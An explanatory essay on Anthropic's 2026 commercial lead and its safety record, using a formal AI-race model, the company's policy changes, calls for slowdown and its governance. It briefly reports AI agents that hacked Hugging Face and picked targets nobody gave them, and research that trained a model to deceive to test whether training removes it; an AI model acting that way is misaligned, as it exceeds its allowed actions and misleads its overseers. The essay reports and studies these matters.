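Anthropic's founders argued that a company that cared about safety had to be among the leaders in AI, where it could set an example for the others. Anthropic took the lead in sales in 2026, with mixed results for safety. It had already dropped its promise to pause development on its own. After it overtook OpenAI, both companies asked for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI copied one of Anthropic's safety measures, but they kept competing.

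### The case for a safety-minded leader

The blogger Dubach, drawing on Dario Amodei's essays and interviews, divides Anthropic's founding argument into two parts. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies build it, so they should be at the frontier. The second is that they can then compete on safety and push their rivals to improve, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Dubach thinks the first part has held up but the second conflicts with what the company has become.

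Anthropic also had a scientific reason to build advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic researchers in 2023 training a version of Claude to deceive people, to test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. A weak model may be unable to deceive anyone, so experiments on it would reveal little about stronger ones.

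The main objection is that a strong competitor makes everyone hurry. OpenAI has less time to test its models if Anthropic may release a better one next month, however good Anthropic's intentions are. Anthropic itself had warned about competition in a March 2023 statement, which also said that nobody yet knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

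Anthropic's supporters and critics can both cite its decision in the summer of 2022 to hold Claude back to avoid starting a race, which OpenAI then started anyway. Supporters can argue that holding back only let someone else go first, while critics can argue that Anthropic then joined the race and made it faster.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this worry as a game in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

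A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

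*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. A lead of 1 would be enough to take every precaution and still tie with an equally enmity-driven rival that took none. The table shows the chance of disaster:

| Lead (Δ) | Low enmity (*e* = 0.25) | Medium enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Full enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
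| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A team far ahead of its rivals can take every precaution, while teams that are nearly level take almost none. On this model, founding another frontier company increases the danger because additional teams tend to narrow the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly at random, that advantage is on average a third of the whole range with two teams and a quarter with three.

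The formula does not include how much the leader cares about safety. Every team already prefers a safe win to a disaster, and a leader that takes more precautions than Δ/*e* loses to the second team. Anthropic's argument therefore works only if the company has a large technical lead, its rivals trust it enough not to mind losing, or something outside the model, such as customers or the law, rewards safety.

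Unlike the companies in the model, real AI companies keep competing after one takes the lead. OpenAI sold $10 billion of products in the third quarter of 2026 while it was behind, so falling behind hurt it far less than losing does in the model. Safety can also help a company sell, since businesses want software that behaves predictably. And a company that is behind can still cause harm. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, when Anthropic was already well ahead in sales.

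The Δ in the formula is a lead in capability, but Anthropic's lead was mostly in revenue. In the autumn, the best model went from being one company's to being the other's within weeks. More revenue buys more computing power, which may eventually widen the technical gap, but in 2026 the two companies were close enough in capability for the formula to predict strong pressure to cut corners.

### What Anthropic gave up before it led

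In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models need as they become more capable. The revision removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that no one would be helped if Anthropic stopped while competitors pushed ahead.

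The lead cannot have caused this change, because Anthropic was still behind. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion that month, and OpenAI's was over $20 billion. The wish to catch up may have contributed, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that.

Kaplan's reasoning fits the race model, in which a team that slows down alone lets a less careful one win, but it fits less well with the idea that other companies would follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar safety policies within a year of Anthropic's first version in 2023, which is good evidence that a safety-minded company can influence its rivals. But Anthropic had evidently stopped expecting them to follow it in a pause.

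Anthropic was also still behind OpenAI when it refused the Pentagon's terms, perhaps its clearest decision of the year to risk business for a principle. Its later lead therefore caused neither that refusal nor its biggest retreat.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 4 June, after the overtaking, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

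Favaro and Clark had written only that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which was not a call for a pause, as the campaign group ControlAI pointed out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. Favaro and Clark also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Kaplan had reasoned in much the same way in February.

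Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic had already removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from that policy.

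Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, including at Anthropic. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had chosen targets nobody had given them, and a more capable group of agents could do the same with far worse results.

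The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Governments seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, admitting outside evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would begin the work. OpenAI's decision is the best example from 2026 of a rival following Anthropic, but this step is the least demanding of the three, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing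 down.

Critics suspected other motives. Both companies wanted to sell shares to the public, and Congress was up for election in November. Sarah Shoker, former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for several years, which is true but does not rule out a commercial benefit.

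OpenAI made the larger sacrifices for safety that month, although it was behind. It said it had paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that it had also ruled out a listing in 2026 over safety concerns. At the end of September, it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But OpenAI had other reasons to delay a listing, including its large losses, and it still released GPT-6.1 Sol that same week. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 days earlier.

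### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suited Anthropic. It also said the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

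The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Wolf's and Babuschkin's companies have had their own commercial interests in AI. Some signatories want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

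According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said Anthropic publicly warned that self-improving AI could kill everyone but privately boasted to investors that it was a "competitive advantage". Anthropic did not immediately reply to the newspaper.

Anthropic had by then publicly made the same case to investors. Its prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, Mint reports. Thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not complete this cycle, and that it will not slow down unilaterally. The charge that Anthropic is racing towards something it considers dangerous is therefore well founded. Whether the world would be safer if Anthropic dropped out depends on how much more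 careful it is than the companies that would replace it.

### Two proposals for limits

In November, Amodei went further and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and governments could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to protect themselves from competitors.

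On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

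Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company held to a perplexity limit could keep improving its models through other kinds of training.

Either kind of agreement would address the problem in the race model. If every team adds the same amount of safety, each team's *c* − *s* falls equally and no team loses its place. Each team would need to be able to check that the others are doing it, and outside evaluators would make that easier.

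However, Anthropic's waiting period would delay every company and preserve the gap between first and second, while OpenAI's limits would stop the leader and let the others catch up. Each company proposed the plan that would help it if Anthropic had the better models. That could be a coincidence. OpenAI's limits would also rise over time, which would reduce the effect on the leader.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

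In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to step aside in this sort of race because it worried that the last stage of development could leave no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

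In the race model's terms, OpenAI promised to reduce its enmity to zero. If all of a leader's rivals did that, the leader could take every precaution even with a tiny lead.

The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but *Our principles*, a newer OpenAI statement from April, reportedly leaves it out. OpenAI wrote there that it was now "a much larger force in the world" and would update its positions. It has not announced withdrawing the promise, so the clause formally stands, though it is doubtful that OpenAI still treats it as binding.

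Neither company is known to have invoked the clause in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue lead would not have triggered it. OpenAI would have to conclude that Anthropic was both close to AGI and likely to get there first, and it could also dispute that Anthropic was safety-conscious. OpenAI acted like an ordinary competitor. In April its revenue chief told staff that Anthropic overstated its sales, and in the summer OpenAI cut prices to win customers back.

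### Who controls Anthropic

Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to put profit first. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets directors give up profit for safety but leaves the amount up to them.

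Two special shares determine who those directors are:

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| Class F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the remaining directors and shareholder proposals |
| Class A | The public, staff and earlier investors | Nearly all the other 49.9% |

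Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. According to Financial Express, each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote after the IPO. Together with the Class F share's 50.1%, this gives the founders about 61% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic cannot dilute the 50.1% by issuing more shares.

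The trust looks like the stronger check, because it chooses most of the board. But thezvi notes that the founders can overrule it if the employees, who have their own special class of shares, side with them. Thezvi also thinks it resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's committee on safety and risk consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

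Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and the trust gains influence. The board then splits into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

Companies that let people charged with protecting their mission override investors have a poor record. Fortune (2026), drawing on a paper by Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, reports that only three companies have ever done so. One failed badly, another has already had a crisis, and Anthropic is the third.

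Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from shareholders but does not reduce the pressure from OpenAI. The founders also stand to gain a lot from growth. Each held roughly 240 million shares and options after the IPO, worth about $30 billion at the 4 December price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would still leave each of them with about $6 billion.

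### What Anthropic told shareholders

Anthropic warned investors that safety could cost them money. It said it may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", and that these could reduce the value of its shares. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes another warning, that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits. This is in effect the same trade-off that drives the race model.

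In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

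Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will give up. Its spending on safety would be better evidence, but a draft of the prospectus gave no figure for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic did say in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

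That allows a rough upper limit on Anthropic's spending on computing for safety research. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing of all kinds in the third quarter. If all of it had gone to research, 6% would be about $600 million, or 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. The true amount was lower, because Anthropic also uses much of its computing power to serve customers. The estimate leaves out safety researchers' salaries and any sales Anthropic lost by delaying or restricting its models.
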